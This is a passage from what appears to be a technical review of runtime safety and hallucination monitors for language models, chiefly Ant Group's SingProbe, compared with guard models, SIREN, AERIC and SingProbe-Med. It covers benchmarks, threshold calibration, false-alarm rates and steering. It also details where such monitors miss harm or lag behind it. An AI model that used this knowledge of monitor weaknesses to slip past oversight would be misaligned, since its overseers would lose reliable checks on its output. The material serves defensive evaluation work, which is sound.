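| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 0.8604 |
| Plain average loss on flash | 0.8535 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.8513 |
| SingProbe on tiny | 0.8508 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.7703 |

SingProbe outscores the best guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, by an average of 0.0124 across eight benchmarks. More than two-thirds of this lead comes from XGuard, where SingProbe scores 0.8588 and Qwen3Guard scores 0.7906. On the other seven, SingProbe's average lead is 0.0045, and Qwen3Guard scores higher on three.

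The comparison also uses Qwen3Guard's strict setting, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, on every benchmark. Choosing the better of its two settings for each benchmark would raise Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's average to 0.8665 and halve SingProbe's lead.

The training data, which includes the official training splits of public safety datasets, may explain more of the result than the training method does. A probe trained with the plain average loss still beats 10 of the 12 guard configurations. SingProbe's method scores 0.0193 higher than that probe but only 0.0076 higher than one trained with the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss, and the smaller difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

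As with hallucination, there is no comparison with a probe trained on only one task. The three rival probes also return query scores, which suggests that the team trained them on several tasks too.

SingProbe's response-safety results depend little on the size of the monitored model. The probe for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scores 0.8681, almost as high as the 0.8715 for the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3. Of the 29 released probes, 22 score higher than the best guard model, which scores 0.8604.

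Independent studies disagree on whether probes are more accurate than guard models. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that SIREN, a detector that reads every layer, is clearly more accurate. They train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep the hidden-state entries with the largest weights. A small neural network then combines the selected entries from all layers, giving more weight to the layers whose probes did best on validation data. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters.

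SIREN had a higher average macro F1 than Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, which other developers had built from the same language models. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful text and the F1 for harmless text. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN averaged 0.867 over seven benchmarks and Qwen3Guard 0.834. On Llama-3.1-8B, SIREN averaged 0.863 and Llama Guard 3 0.770.

However, SIREN was trained on the training splits of all seven benchmarks. More than half of its lead over Qwen3Guard-4B comes from OpenAI's moderation dataset, where SIREN scored 0.912 and Qwen3Guard-4B scored 0.783. Think, a benchmark of reasoning traces that Jiao and colleagues left out of SIREN's training, provides better evidence. SIREN beat the guard models there too, by an average of 11.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter models.

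Li and Xue's probe, by contrast, did worse than guard models when tested against human labels. It was trained on labels from a single guard model, while SIREN and SingProbe were trained on many datasets. The quality and variety of the labels may therefore matter as much as whether a detector uses hidden states or text.

### Queries and harmless text

SingProbe detects unsafe queries nearly as well as the best guard model. Over six benchmarks, it averages an F1 of 0.8674 on flash and 0.8561 on tiny, compared with 0.8714 for YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, scores 0.8683. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes SingProbe's 0.8825 on the ExpGuardTest benchmark as the best result, but its own results table lists Granite Guardian at 0.9115.

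How the scores are produced matters more to an operator than these small differences. The averaged query scores come from a reply of up to 512 tokens, so the verdict arrives after the model has started answering, later than a guard model's check on the query. The published F1 doesn't measure how well SingProbe would do from the query alone.

To measure false alarms, the team had the models answer questions from five ordinary datasets. On flash, SingProbe flagged an average of 0.01% of responses and 0.08% of queries, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in its strict setting flagged 0.06% and 0.12%. But four of the five datasets contain mathematics, programming or school science questions, which rarely resemble harmful content. Almost all the false alarms came from the fifth, a collection of general instructions called Dolly, where SingProbe flagged 0.07% of responses and Qwen3Guard flagged 0.28%. An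 assistant that often discusses medicine, crime or weapons could have a much higher false alarm rate.

### Where a response turns unsafe

A runtime monitor should not flag a response while the text is harmless, but should flag it soon after it becomes harmful. A single label for the whole response can't be used to test this because it doesn't show where the harm begins. Unsafe responses in existing datasets mostly turn harmful early, so a detector that is actually reacting to the user's request can appear to catch harmful text quickly.

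Ant Group's team built SingStreamBench to separate these cases. The team started with queries and responses from existing safety datasets and kept only those whose labels passed a check by each of three language models. It then split each response into sentences and used another model call to judge the first sentence alone, then the first two together, and so on. The onset is the start of the sentence that first makes the text unsafe.

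Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat. The response explains how door locks work, then mentions that landlords often keep spare keys, then describes how to trick the landlord into handing one over. The first two sentences are safe together, but adding the third makes the response unsafe, so the onset of unsafe content is the start of the third sentence. Judging the sentences together also catches an instruction such as "now add the second one slowly", which is harmful only because of the sentences before it.

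The onset is still approximate. The third sentence might begin with "You could call the landlord and", and those tokens would count as unsafe even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. Even an excellent monitor would give some of them low scores.

The benchmark has six tiers, each designed to expose a different mistake.

| Tier | Query | Response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
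| 1 | Harmful | Refusal | False alarms caused by the query |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening and safe continuation | False alarms caused by the opening |
| 3 | Original | Safe background or disclaimer, then harmful text | Detection after a safe opening |
| 4 | Original with background text added | Original harmful response | Detection after a complicated query |
| 5 | One harmful question and one to three harmless ones | Safe text, then harmful text | Detection when both query and response are complicated |

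The core set contains 210 human-checked samples, and the full set has 2,428. The team also tested on FineHarm, the older dataset, whose token labels they consider noisy. The main measure is token-level AUC, which compares the scores of individual tokens rather than whole responses.

| Detector | SingStreamBench | Full set | FineHarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe on flash | 0.9599 | 0.9294 | 0.9549 | 0.9481 |
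| SingProbe on tiny | 0.9529 | 0.9340 | 0.9568 | 0.9479 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss on flash | 0.9533 | 0.9344 | 0.9557 | 0.9478 |
| Plain average loss on flash | 0.9175 | 0.9043 | 0.9467 | 0.9228 |
| Kelp loss on flash | 0.9090 | 0.8981 | 0.9509 | 0.9193 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict setting | 0.8896 | 0.8528 | 0.9540 | 0.8988 |

SingProbe and the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss perform about equally well, and both perform much better than the plain average loss. This supports the idea that training should focus on high-scoring tokens.

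SingProbe's average lead of 0.049 over the best streaming guard comes almost entirely from SingStreamBench, Ant Group's own benchmark. On FineHarm, SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B both score 0.9549. SingStreamBench may be the better test, since it includes long safe openings and people checked its core set. But Kimi-K2.6 marked where harm begins in the benchmark and also labelled some of SingProbe's training data, so SingProbe may have learned to reproduce its labels. A test with onsets marked independently by people would show how much of the lead is real.

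The probe trained with the Kelp loss shows why one label per response isn't enough. It has the highest average AUC for whole responses, 0.9912 compared with 0.9887 for SingProbe, but the lowest token-level AUC of the four probes on flash. It is very good at detecting unsafe responses but less good at locating the unsafe content within them.

Token-level AUC doesn't directly measure how quickly a monitor detects unsafe content. Two monitors with the same AUC might raise the alarm at the first harmful word or 50 tokens later, depending on their thresholds and on which tokens they score highly. The *SingProbe Technical Report* doesn't give the average number of tokens between the start of unsafe content and the alarm.

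Jiao and colleagues tested timing more directly on Think, where annotators had marked the harmful span in each reasoning trace. They checked whether SIREN had flagged a trace by the end of that span, and again up to 256 tokens later. SIREN caught more harmful traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every point, although it was not trained on partial text. But this test measures only recall on unsafe traces, so a detector that flags more traces overall, both safe and unsafe, would also do well on it.

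SIREN averages the hidden states of all tokens so far, which could delay alarms in long responses. If 20 harmful tokens follow 180 harmless ones, the harmful tokens make up only 10% of the average. SingProbe scores each token and doesn't dilute the signal in this way.

Larger language models don't make it easier to locate harm. SIREN did better in streaming on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than on the 4-billion-parameter one, and Jiao and colleagues offer no firm explanation. SingProbe's average token-level AUC is also higher on that 0.6-billion-parameter model (0.9410) than on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 (0.9339), although the larger model gives better results for whole responses.

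SingStreamBench marks only the onset of unsafe content. A harmless response with a wrong date counts as safe throughout, so the benchmark can't measure how quickly a joint monitor detects a hallucination.

### Responses the model writes itself

For free generation, Ant Group's team had the Ling models answer prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard and XSTest, and four detectors classified the answers. The team scored each detector against the majority vote of the other three. The table shows average F1 over the three datasets.

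| Detector | Flash | Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 0.6452 | 0.4726 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.5964 | 0.5846 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.5863 | 0.5212 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.5235 | 0.5175 |

SingProbe is the best of the four on flash and the worst on tiny. Its tiny version scored 0.8508 in the teacher-forced test, close to the leading guard models, so good results on existing responses don't guarantee good results on new ones.

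About 90% of SingProbe's lead over YuFeng-XGuard on flash comes from XSTest, where very few answers were unsafe. The smallest whole-number counts that fit the published figures for all four detectors give a set of 1,338 answers. On those counts, SingProbe and the majority would have agreed that 10 answers were unsafe and disagreed on 17. Qwen3Guard would also have disagreed with the majority on 17, but they would have agreed on only 3 unsafe answers. With so few cases, a few different verdicts could change the ranking. On HarmBench, where unsafe answers were more common, SingProbe's F1 of 0.7586 is below YuFeng-XGuard's 0.7925 and GPT-OSS-120B's 0.8112.

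The majority vote measures agreement, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. If SingProbe alone flags a harmful answer, its correct alarm is counted as a false one. If the other three all miss some kind of harmful content, SingProbe scores higher by missing it too.

When two detectors flag an answer and two don't, the method marks all four wrong, whatever the answer contains, because it grades each detector against the majority of the other three. If a detector flagged the answer, two of the other three didn't, so its flag counts as a false alarm. If a detector didn't flag the answer, two of the other three did, so it is marked as having missed unsafe content.

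The test can still show whether a probe stops working when the model writes its own text, because such a probe would disagree with the three other detectors far more often than they disagreed with one another. That didn't happen on flash, where SingProbe's accuracy against the vote was 96.4% and the others' ranged from 96.1% to 96.6%. On tiny, SingProbe's was 80.9% and the others' were all above 87%, which is a reason to be wary of that version. To establish which detector is most accurate, people would have to label the answers, especially those on which the detectors disagree.

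### Predicting harm before it appears

A monitor might also detect that a harmless response is about to become harmful. Ant Group's team tested this with 500 safe response openings, 350 from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. The team recorded SingProbe's safety score at the last token of each opening, had Ling-3.0-flash continue the response eight times, and used YuFeng-XGuard to classify the results as safe or unsafe.

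On average, 12% of the continuations were unsafe. The share rose from about 2% for the lowest-scoring openings to 43% for the highest-scoring ones. The openings contained no harmful text, so the score must reflect something else that helps predict later harm.

SingProbe could simply be detecting the user's request. A harmful request makes a harmful continuation more likely, and its influence remains in the hidden states while the model writes a safe opening. Comparing several safe openings written for the same request would show whether SingProbe also detects where the response is heading. Even in the highest group, 57% of the continuations stayed safe, so a system that stopped every response at that point would stop more safe continuations than unsafe ones.

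The team's second experiment compares different continuations of the same text. It used 16 safe openings, each of which had led to unsafe text in three to five of its eight initial continuations. For each opening, the model wrote 24 different 64-token continuations, or branches, for a total of 384. The team recorded SingProbe's score at the end of each branch and had the model continue every branch eight times, producing 3,072 complete responses. It then discarded the highest-scoring branches and measured how many responses from the remaining branches were unsafe.

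SingProbe was very good at finding the worst branches but less good at picking out the safest. When branches were discarded at random, about 76% of the remaining responses were unsafe. Discarding the half with the highest SingProbe scores reduced this to 53%, which implies that about 99% of the responses from the discarded branches were unsafe, so no other choice of half could have done noticeably better. Discarding the top-scoring 90% reduced the unsafe share to about 22%, whereas a perfect choice would have brought it close to zero.

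Sixteen openings are a small sample, and the 24 branches from each opening resemble each other, so the 3,072 responses provide much less evidence than 3,072 independent ones would. The team also chose openings that could lead to either safe or unsafe responses, which makes the method look more useful than it would be on ordinary requests. The 76% is puzzling because only 38% to 63% of the initial continuations from each opening were unsafe, and the team doesn't explain the rise.

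Some branches may also have become harmful within their 64 tokens. SingProbe would then be detecting harm already in the text, which is useful for choosing a branch but isn't prediction. The method takes a lot of compute too, since the system must generate 1,536 tokens across 24 branches before it can choose one.

The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) is designed for prediction, and especially for implicit harm, such as a polite reply that encourages someone to do something dangerous. It reads one layer and has only 387 trainable parameters, divided among three linear probes. One estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens (f). Another looks for signs that the response is supportive or sets safe limits (c). The last measures how far the hidden state has moved from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe responses (r). The raw score at each token is

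g = f − αc + βr

where α and β are positive weights. The monitor then smooths the score by adding 0.3 times the latest value to 0.7 times the previous average. If the average starts at 0 and the raw score jumps to 2 and stays there, the average rises to 0.60, 1.02, 1.31 and 1.52. With the threshold of 1.39 that the developers chose for Qwen3-8B, the alarm comes at the fourth token.

The table compares the monitor's AUC on Qwen3-8B with that of Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B on two sets of implicitly harmful text. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

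| Dataset | AERIC | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DiaSafety (conversation) | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) |
| Harmful Advice | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |

The intervals overlap, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established. Prediction alone also contributes less than the design suggests, since the probe for upcoming harm had an AUC of only 0.687 on Harmful Advice when used by itself. Adding the probe for supportive text raised the AUC to 0.843, probably because that probe reduces false alarms on firm but responsible advice.

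The early-warning results look far stronger. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of Qwen3-8B's answers, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B did so for 11%. But *AERIC* sets the monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration responses and leaves the guard at its default setting. The guard would probably flag more answers too if its threshold were that permissive. The system prompt also told the model not to refuse, so the test can't show whether the monitor adds anything to the model's own refusals.

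The monitor flagged 57.5% of the answers within the first eight tokens, which is only a few words. As with SingProbe's scores on safe openings, much of this apparent ability to predict unsafe content may come from recognising a harmful request.

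## Setting thresholds and responding to two kinds of alarm

An operator has to choose the threshold at which a score raises an alarm and decide what the system does in response. A joint monitor needs a separate threshold for each risk, because false alarms are much more common for hallucination than for safety and the two risks call for different responses.

### Why a good AUC doesn't provide a usable threshold

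*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well detectors work at the strict thresholds that operators usually need. It studies selective prediction, in which a system answers a question only if its estimated risk of error is low enough. The operator sets a target, such as that at most 10% of the answers the system gives are wrong. The system then uses labelled questions to find the most permissive threshold that meets it.

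They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. One risk score was semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers. Another came from a linear probe that reads the hidden state just before the answer starts and predicts whether the answer will be correct. They also trained a small classifier to combine the two. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. The last column gives the average difference between the target error rate and the actual one, for targets from 5% to 30%.

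| Risk score | AUC | Average gap from target |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 4.5 percentage points |
| Probe | 0.888 | 6.3 percentage points |
| Both combined | 0.910 | 7.7 percentage points |

The combined score ranked answers best but was worst at meeting the target error rate. This is one case, and each test set had only 150 questions, so the differences are uncertain. The measure also counts an error rate below the target as a miss, which is harmless. In most of the other comparisons, adding the probe improved both the ranking and the accuracy of the threshold.

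Semantic entropy has a more basic problem with confident errors, because no threshold can separate answers that have the same score. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers had an entropy of 0, meaning all ten samples agreed, and some of these were wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of 0 and 60 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that lets the system answer anything accepts all 400, which gives an error rate of 15%. A 5% target is then impossible, however well the score ranks the other 600 answers.

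Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. The probe helped lower the floor because it gave different scores to answers with the same entropy, and wrong answers often scored higher. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the methods that included the probe reached error rates below 15% while still answering a useful share of questions, but the methods based on entropy alone did not.

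A probe does not always provide a usable threshold. Gemma 3 4B answered only 17% of one set of medical questions correctly. The combined score had an AUC of 0.789 there, the best of any method, but the average gap from the target was 65.7 percentage points, about the same as for a system that never answers. Apparently no threshold let the system answer questions and meet even a 30% target.

### Calibrating an alarm

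An operator can choose a threshold by testing candidates on labelled responses. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do this. Their monitor checks a score at each step and raises an alarm the first time it crosses a fixed threshold. To limit false alarms, the operator collects n harmless responses and counts how many of them, k, would trigger an alarm at any point. The operator then picks the most sensitive threshold for which

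(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 999 harmless responses and a limit of 5%, up to 49 of them may trigger an alarm. The extra 1 allows for the next response, which the operator hasn't seen yet.

This method, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the false-positive rate stays within the limit only on average across possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher rate. A stricter version replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound, so the operator can be, for example, 95% confident that the threshold meets the limit. This version usually needs more data and misses more unsafe responses.

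Both versions need a lot of data when the limit is very low. For a limit of 0.01%, the basic method needs at least 9,999 harmless responses, none of which may trigger an alarm. For 95% confidence, the operator would need about 30,000 harmless responses without an alarm, because a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.01% has about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on that many (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05).

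Both guarantees assume that the calibration data and the deployed system's responses are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of users, topics and model behaviour. A new model version or an attacker who adapts to the monitor breaks this assumption. The guarantees also require correct labels. If the calibration set for hallucination contains wrong answers labelled as correct, the operator will try to avoid flagging them and so set the threshold too high.

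A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything, because a monitor that never raises an alarm meets every such limit. If the operator calibrates the threshold on unsafe responses, the same method can instead limit the share of them that the monitor misses. But a single threshold can't guarantee low rates of both false alarms and misses unless the score separates safe and unsafe responses well.

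Schirmer and colleagues showed this with step-by-step mathematics solutions from Mistral-7B. A separate verifier model scored each step, and the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions at a false-positive rate of about 30%. When they replaced the verifier's score with the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own tokens, the monitor caught only about 50%. Calibration limited the false alarms in both cases but couldn't make up for the weaker signal.

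They also compared their method with more elaborate monitors that use the whole sequence of scores. On the mathematics problems, those monitors detected more wrong solutions, but much later than the simple threshold, which flagged them about halfway through. None of the experiments used a hidden-state probe, but the method works with any score.

### Why longer responses cause more false alarms

With max-pooling, if each token in a harmless response has a chance q of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm over n tokens is

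1 − (1 − q)^n

For q = 0.0001, this is about 1% over 100 tokens and 9.5% over 1,000. To keep the rate at 1% for 1,000-token responses, the operator would need a stricter threshold that lowers q to about 0.00001.

Token scores aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. A phrase that misleads the probe tends to raise several scores in a row. If false alarms always came in runs of ten tokens, a 1,000-token response with the same average rate per token would have only about a 1% chance of containing any. High scores may also be concentrated in certain responses, such as those about poisons or crime. For a given average rate per token, the chance of a false alarm in a response can't exceed n × q, which is 10% here, so the independent case is close to the worst case.

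Calibrating on whole responses accounts for this dependence without the operator having to model it, but the resulting threshold suits the mix of lengths in the calibration data. If those responses average 200 tokens and users start asking for 2,000-token reports, the false-positive rate will probably rise. An operator should measure the rate separately for short, medium and long responses. The final length is unknown during generation, but the threshold can depend on how many tokens the model has written so far. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

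The monitor can also take the highest score over a shorter piece of text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses the highest token score within each entity, such as a name or date. This shows which claim to check, and the score for each entity doesn't depend on the length of the whole response. But a longer response still contains more entities that the monitor could wrongly flag.

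Another option is to require evidence from several tokens. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + e_t)

where e_t is the evidence from the latest token, negative for ordinary text and positive for suspicious text. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. Suppose ordinary tokens count as −0.5, suspicious ones count as +1 and the alarm level is 3. One isolated suspicious token raises the total to 1, and two ordinary tokens bring it back to 0. Three suspicious tokens in a row trigger an alarm.

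*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tests a version that learns how much evidence each token provides. At the same false-alarm rate, this version detected hallucinations 11 to 13 tokens after they began, compared with 31 for a linear detector that scores each token separately. These delays cover only the hallucinations each method caught, so they don't show which method misses fewer. Even an 11-token delay is too long to stop a wrong date before the model finishes writing it.

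### Why the two scores need separate thresholds

SingProbe's response-safety score has a false-positive rate of about 0.01% on flash, or 10 alarms in 100,000 harmless responses. That rate is an unweighted average over five datasets. Pooling all the responses gives 0.03%, or 30 alarms, because Dolly, which produces most of the false alarms, then has more weight.

The choice of average also matters for the tiny model, where the two figures are 0.04% and 0.07%. The 0.07% figure comes from the model card for *Ling 3.0 tiny singprobe* by inclusionAI, which publishes Ant Group's open models.

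If an operator set the hallucination threshold for an assumed false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor would raise 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 correct responses. That is 500 times as many as the safety score would raise at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

Using a false-positive rate of 0.01% for both scores would avoid these alarms but make the hallucination score almost useless. SingProbe's average hallucination AUC on flash's own answers is 0.73. If the scores of correct and hallucinated answers followed bell curves of equal width, the monitor would catch about 21% of hallucinations at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only about 0.2% at 0.01%. Real scores may be distributed differently, so the operator has to measure the recall. Using 5% for both scores would interrupt 5,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations.

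The two scores also need separate thresholds. A score of 0.7 may mean a different probability of a problem for hallucination than for safety, because the two tasks have different training data and the training loss gives extra weight to high-scoring tokens. For the free-generation safety test, Ant Group's team adjusted the probe's bias and then used a threshold of 0.5. Adjusting the bias is equivalent to moving the threshold. For example, subtracting 2.2 from every raw score before the sigmoid turns an output of 0.9 into 0.5 but leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged.

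Having two alarms also increases the total number of false alarms. If the false-alarm limits are 0.01% for safety and 5% for hallucination, up to 5.01% of good responses can trigger at least one alarm.

An operator can combine several scores for the same risk into one alarm. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) compares each score with scores from a calibration set of prompts that didn't lead to hallucinations. Each comparison gives a p-value, which is small if few of those prompts scored as high. The method then adjusts for the number of scores, even if they depend on one another, and limits the overall false-alarm rate if the calibration set is large enough. It could combine a probe's score with semantic entropy, for instance.

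### Matching the response to the risk

How drastic the response to an alarm should be depends partly on how often the alarm is right. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 answers contain hallucinations, and the monitor catches 21% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 2,100 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are right. Now suppose that 0.1% of the answers are harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of those at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It raises 80 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 89% of its alarms are right. At a false-positive rate of 0.03%, that share would fall to 73%.

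On these assumptions, the system can reasonably stop a response after a safety alarm. If it also stopped the response after every hallucination alarm, it would block about two correct answers for every wrong one. The table lists suggested actions for the main cases.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| High safety score | Stop and withhold the unsent text |
| Borderline safety score | Pause and run a guard model, then ask a person if the case remains unclear |
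| High hallucination score, source available | Retrieve the source and check or rewrite the claim |
| High hallucination score on a factual question, no source | Abstain |
| Moderate hallucination score | Show the answer with a warning |
| Both scores high | Stop first, and send to a person if the subject is high-stakes |

Retrieving a source is often the best response to a hallucination alarm because it adds information the model may not have had. It is the wrong response to a safety alarm because a reliable source could make harmful instructions more accurate. Abstaining is easiest before the answer begins, so it works well with a probe that uses only the question. Once the user has seen part of an answer, the system can only correct or withdraw it. An operator can reduce this problem by holding back each sentence until the monitor has scored it, though this slightly delays the answer.

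A graded response needs more than one threshold. *Token-Guard* (2026) sets an upper and a lower threshold for each passage. It immediately accepts passages that score above the upper threshold and can rewrite those that fall between the two. A joint monitor could similarly use two hallucination thresholds, showing a warning at the lower one and starting a document search at the higher one.

Results for *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a hallucination detector that reads activity from several layers, show the risk of stopping generation too readily. At a threshold of 0.70, it flags the tokens of hallucinated names and similar details with a precision of 71.8% and a recall of 68.4%. Stopping generation at this threshold would save an average of 18.4 further tokens per hallucinated answer, but more than a quarter of the flagged tokens would be false alarms. The paper therefore recommends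 that anyone who uses the score to stop generation also track false interruptions, the overhead of restarting and the quality of the answers that users see.

Staff time limits human review. At two minutes per case, the 6,600 hallucination alarms in the example would take 220 hours to review, while the 90 safety alarms would take three hours. Reviewers could therefore check every safety alarm but only some of the hallucination alarms, such as those about medicine or law.

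### When a false statement is itself the harm

Responding separately to the two alarms works less well when a false statement is itself dangerous, as with a wrong dose. SingProbe-Med treats these errors as a single risk. It monitors AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, and steers the model's next words instead of stopping a risky answer. It uses four signals. Eligibility (E) marks text that makes a medical claim that could have serious consequences. Global risk (G) measures risk for the whole response, and future risk (F) measures the risk of an error within the next 32 tokens. Error boundary (B) marks the point where an error can first be confirmed.

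Each signal has its own threshold, and global risk has a high and a medium one. The system intervenes if

E is high, and either G is high, or G is at least medium and F or B is high.

Strong evidence about the whole response is therefore enough on its own, but moderate evidence needs support from a signal about timing. The next table applies this rule with invented thresholds of 0.5 for E, 0.8 and 0.5 for G, and 0.6 for both F and B.

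| E | G | F | B | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes, because G is high |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes, because G is medium and F is high |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No, because neither F nor B is high |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No, because E is too low |

To intervene, the system runs a second version of AntAngelMed alongside the original. Ant Group's team trained this version on unsafe medical answers, so it favours the kind of error the system is trying to avoid. For each of the original model's most likely next tokens, the system calculates

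new score = (1 + α) × original model's score − α × risky version's score

Suppose the original model gives "500" a score of 2.0 and "5000" a score of 1.8, while the risky version gives them 1.0 and 3.0. With α = 2, the new scores are 4.0 and −0.6, so the model becomes much more likely to write "500". The system considers only tokens that the original model ranks highly, so the risky version can't introduce unlikely words.

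The team combined global risk with eligibility, which raised the AUC from 0.828 to 0.853. They set thresholds on development data to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%, 5% or 1%, then measured performance on new responses. Recall was 51.70% and precision was 92.34% at the 10% limit, 32.44% and 93.93% at 5%, and 11.98% and 96.77% at 1%.

The high precision depends on how common harmful cases were in the test data. If π is the share of harmful cases, then

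π / (1 − π) = precision / (1 − precision) × false-positive rate / recall

At the 10% cap, this gives (0.9234 / 0.0766) × (0.10 / 0.5170) ≈ 2.33, so π is about 70%. The other two caps give 70% and 71%. These estimates assume that the false-positive rate on the new data equalled the cap. They agree closely, so about 70% of the test cases were probably harmful.

Real medical questions should lead to harmful answers far less often. The following table uses the same recall and false-positive rates, but with only 1% of responses harmful (1,000 out of 100,000).

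| False-positive cap | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 × 0.5170 = 517 | 99,000 × 0.10 = 9,900 | 517 / 10,417 = 5.0% |
| 5% | 1,000 × 0.3244 = 324 | 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950 | 324 / 5,274 = 6.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 × 0.1198 = 120 | 99,000 × 0.01 = 990 | 120 / 1,110 = 10.8% |

Even at the strictest setting, about nine in ten alarms would be false, and the monitor would miss 880 of the 1,000 harmful responses. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.12%. SingProbe-Med would therefore be a poor tool for stopping answers. False alarms are less harmful with steering, because the user still gets an answer, which may be correct.

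To measure how often steering helps, the team compared answers to the same prompts with and without it, classifying each answer as safe, uncertain or an error. The full intervention continues until the system's release condition is met, while a shorter version steers more strongly but for at most 64 tokens.

| Change in the answer | Full intervention | 64-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error became safe or uncertain | 25.03% of errors | 24.30% of errors |
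| Error became safe | 12.58% of errors | 11.72% of errors |
| Safe answer became uncertain or an error | 1.84% of safe answers | 2.53% of safe answers |

The full intervention mitigated a quarter of the errors but completely repaired only an eighth. The 64-token version achieved nearly as much with far less computing time. It takes an estimated 39.2 seconds per request, compared with 37.3 seconds for the model alone and 60.9 seconds when both versions run throughout.

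The intervention also often starts too late to prevent an error. Among responses with a confirmable error, 45% of first interventions came after the point where the error became confirmable, so the system could change only what followed.

The system seems to have intervened much more often in this test than in the tests with false-positive caps. Where the full intervention started, it mitigated 30.27% of errors and made 6.78% of safe answers worse. The overall rates were 25.03% and 1.84%, which implies that it started on about 83% of errors (25.03 / 30.27) and 27% of safe answers (1.84 / 6.78). The 64-token version gives the same two percentages. The correction results therefore probably don't show how well the system would work with a false-positive rate of 10% or lower.

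Selective intervention protected the model's general abilities. The system never intervened on five of six benchmark groups, so those scores did not change. Steering every answer reduced the average score on the AIME mathematics competitions from 66.67 to 60.00. The *SingProbe Technical Report* says steering every answer gave lower scores than SingProbe-Med on all six groups, but its results show that steering every answer scored slightly higher on AlignBench, 8.465 compared with 8.435.

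The base rate affects the value of steering as well as the precision of the alarms. If 1% of 100,000 answers contained errors, the full intervention would mitigate about 250 of the 1,000 errors and fully repair about 126 of them. It would also make about 1,820 of the 99,000 safe answers worse. More answers would improve than get worse only if more than about 7% contained errors. This comparison weights all changes equally, although preventing an overdose matters more than making a safe answer uncertain.

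The damage might be smaller in ordinary use. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the system intervened on only 4.69% of examples. If it intervened on the same share of the 99,000 safe answers, and 6.78% of those interventions made the answer worse, about 315 answers would get worse. That is still more than the 250 errors mitigated, and the system might also catch fewer errors if it intervened less often. Before turning on the intervention, an operator should test it on a sample of real questions and have clinicians compare the answers with and without it.

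## Checking what the scores measure

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies a risk, such as the format of the prompt or the presence of an instruction. An ordinary test set rarely exposes this, because the same correlation usually appears in both the training and test data. Each check below breaks one such correlation and measures how much accuracy remains. The last check, which varies truth and harm independently, is specific to a joint monitor, while the others apply to any probe.

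### Unseen datasets

A builder should first test each score on a dataset from a source that supplied none of the training data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, using Llama-2-7B, then tested them on SQuAD. One of them, ReDeEP, compares how much the model attends to the supplied text with how much its layers add from stored knowledge. The table gives the AUCs.

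| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.7951 | 0.5139 |
| SAPLMA | 0.7486 | 0.5520 |
| ReDeEP | 0.7324 | 0.5163 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.7105 | 0.4845 |
| Random forest | 0.6994 | 0.5033 |

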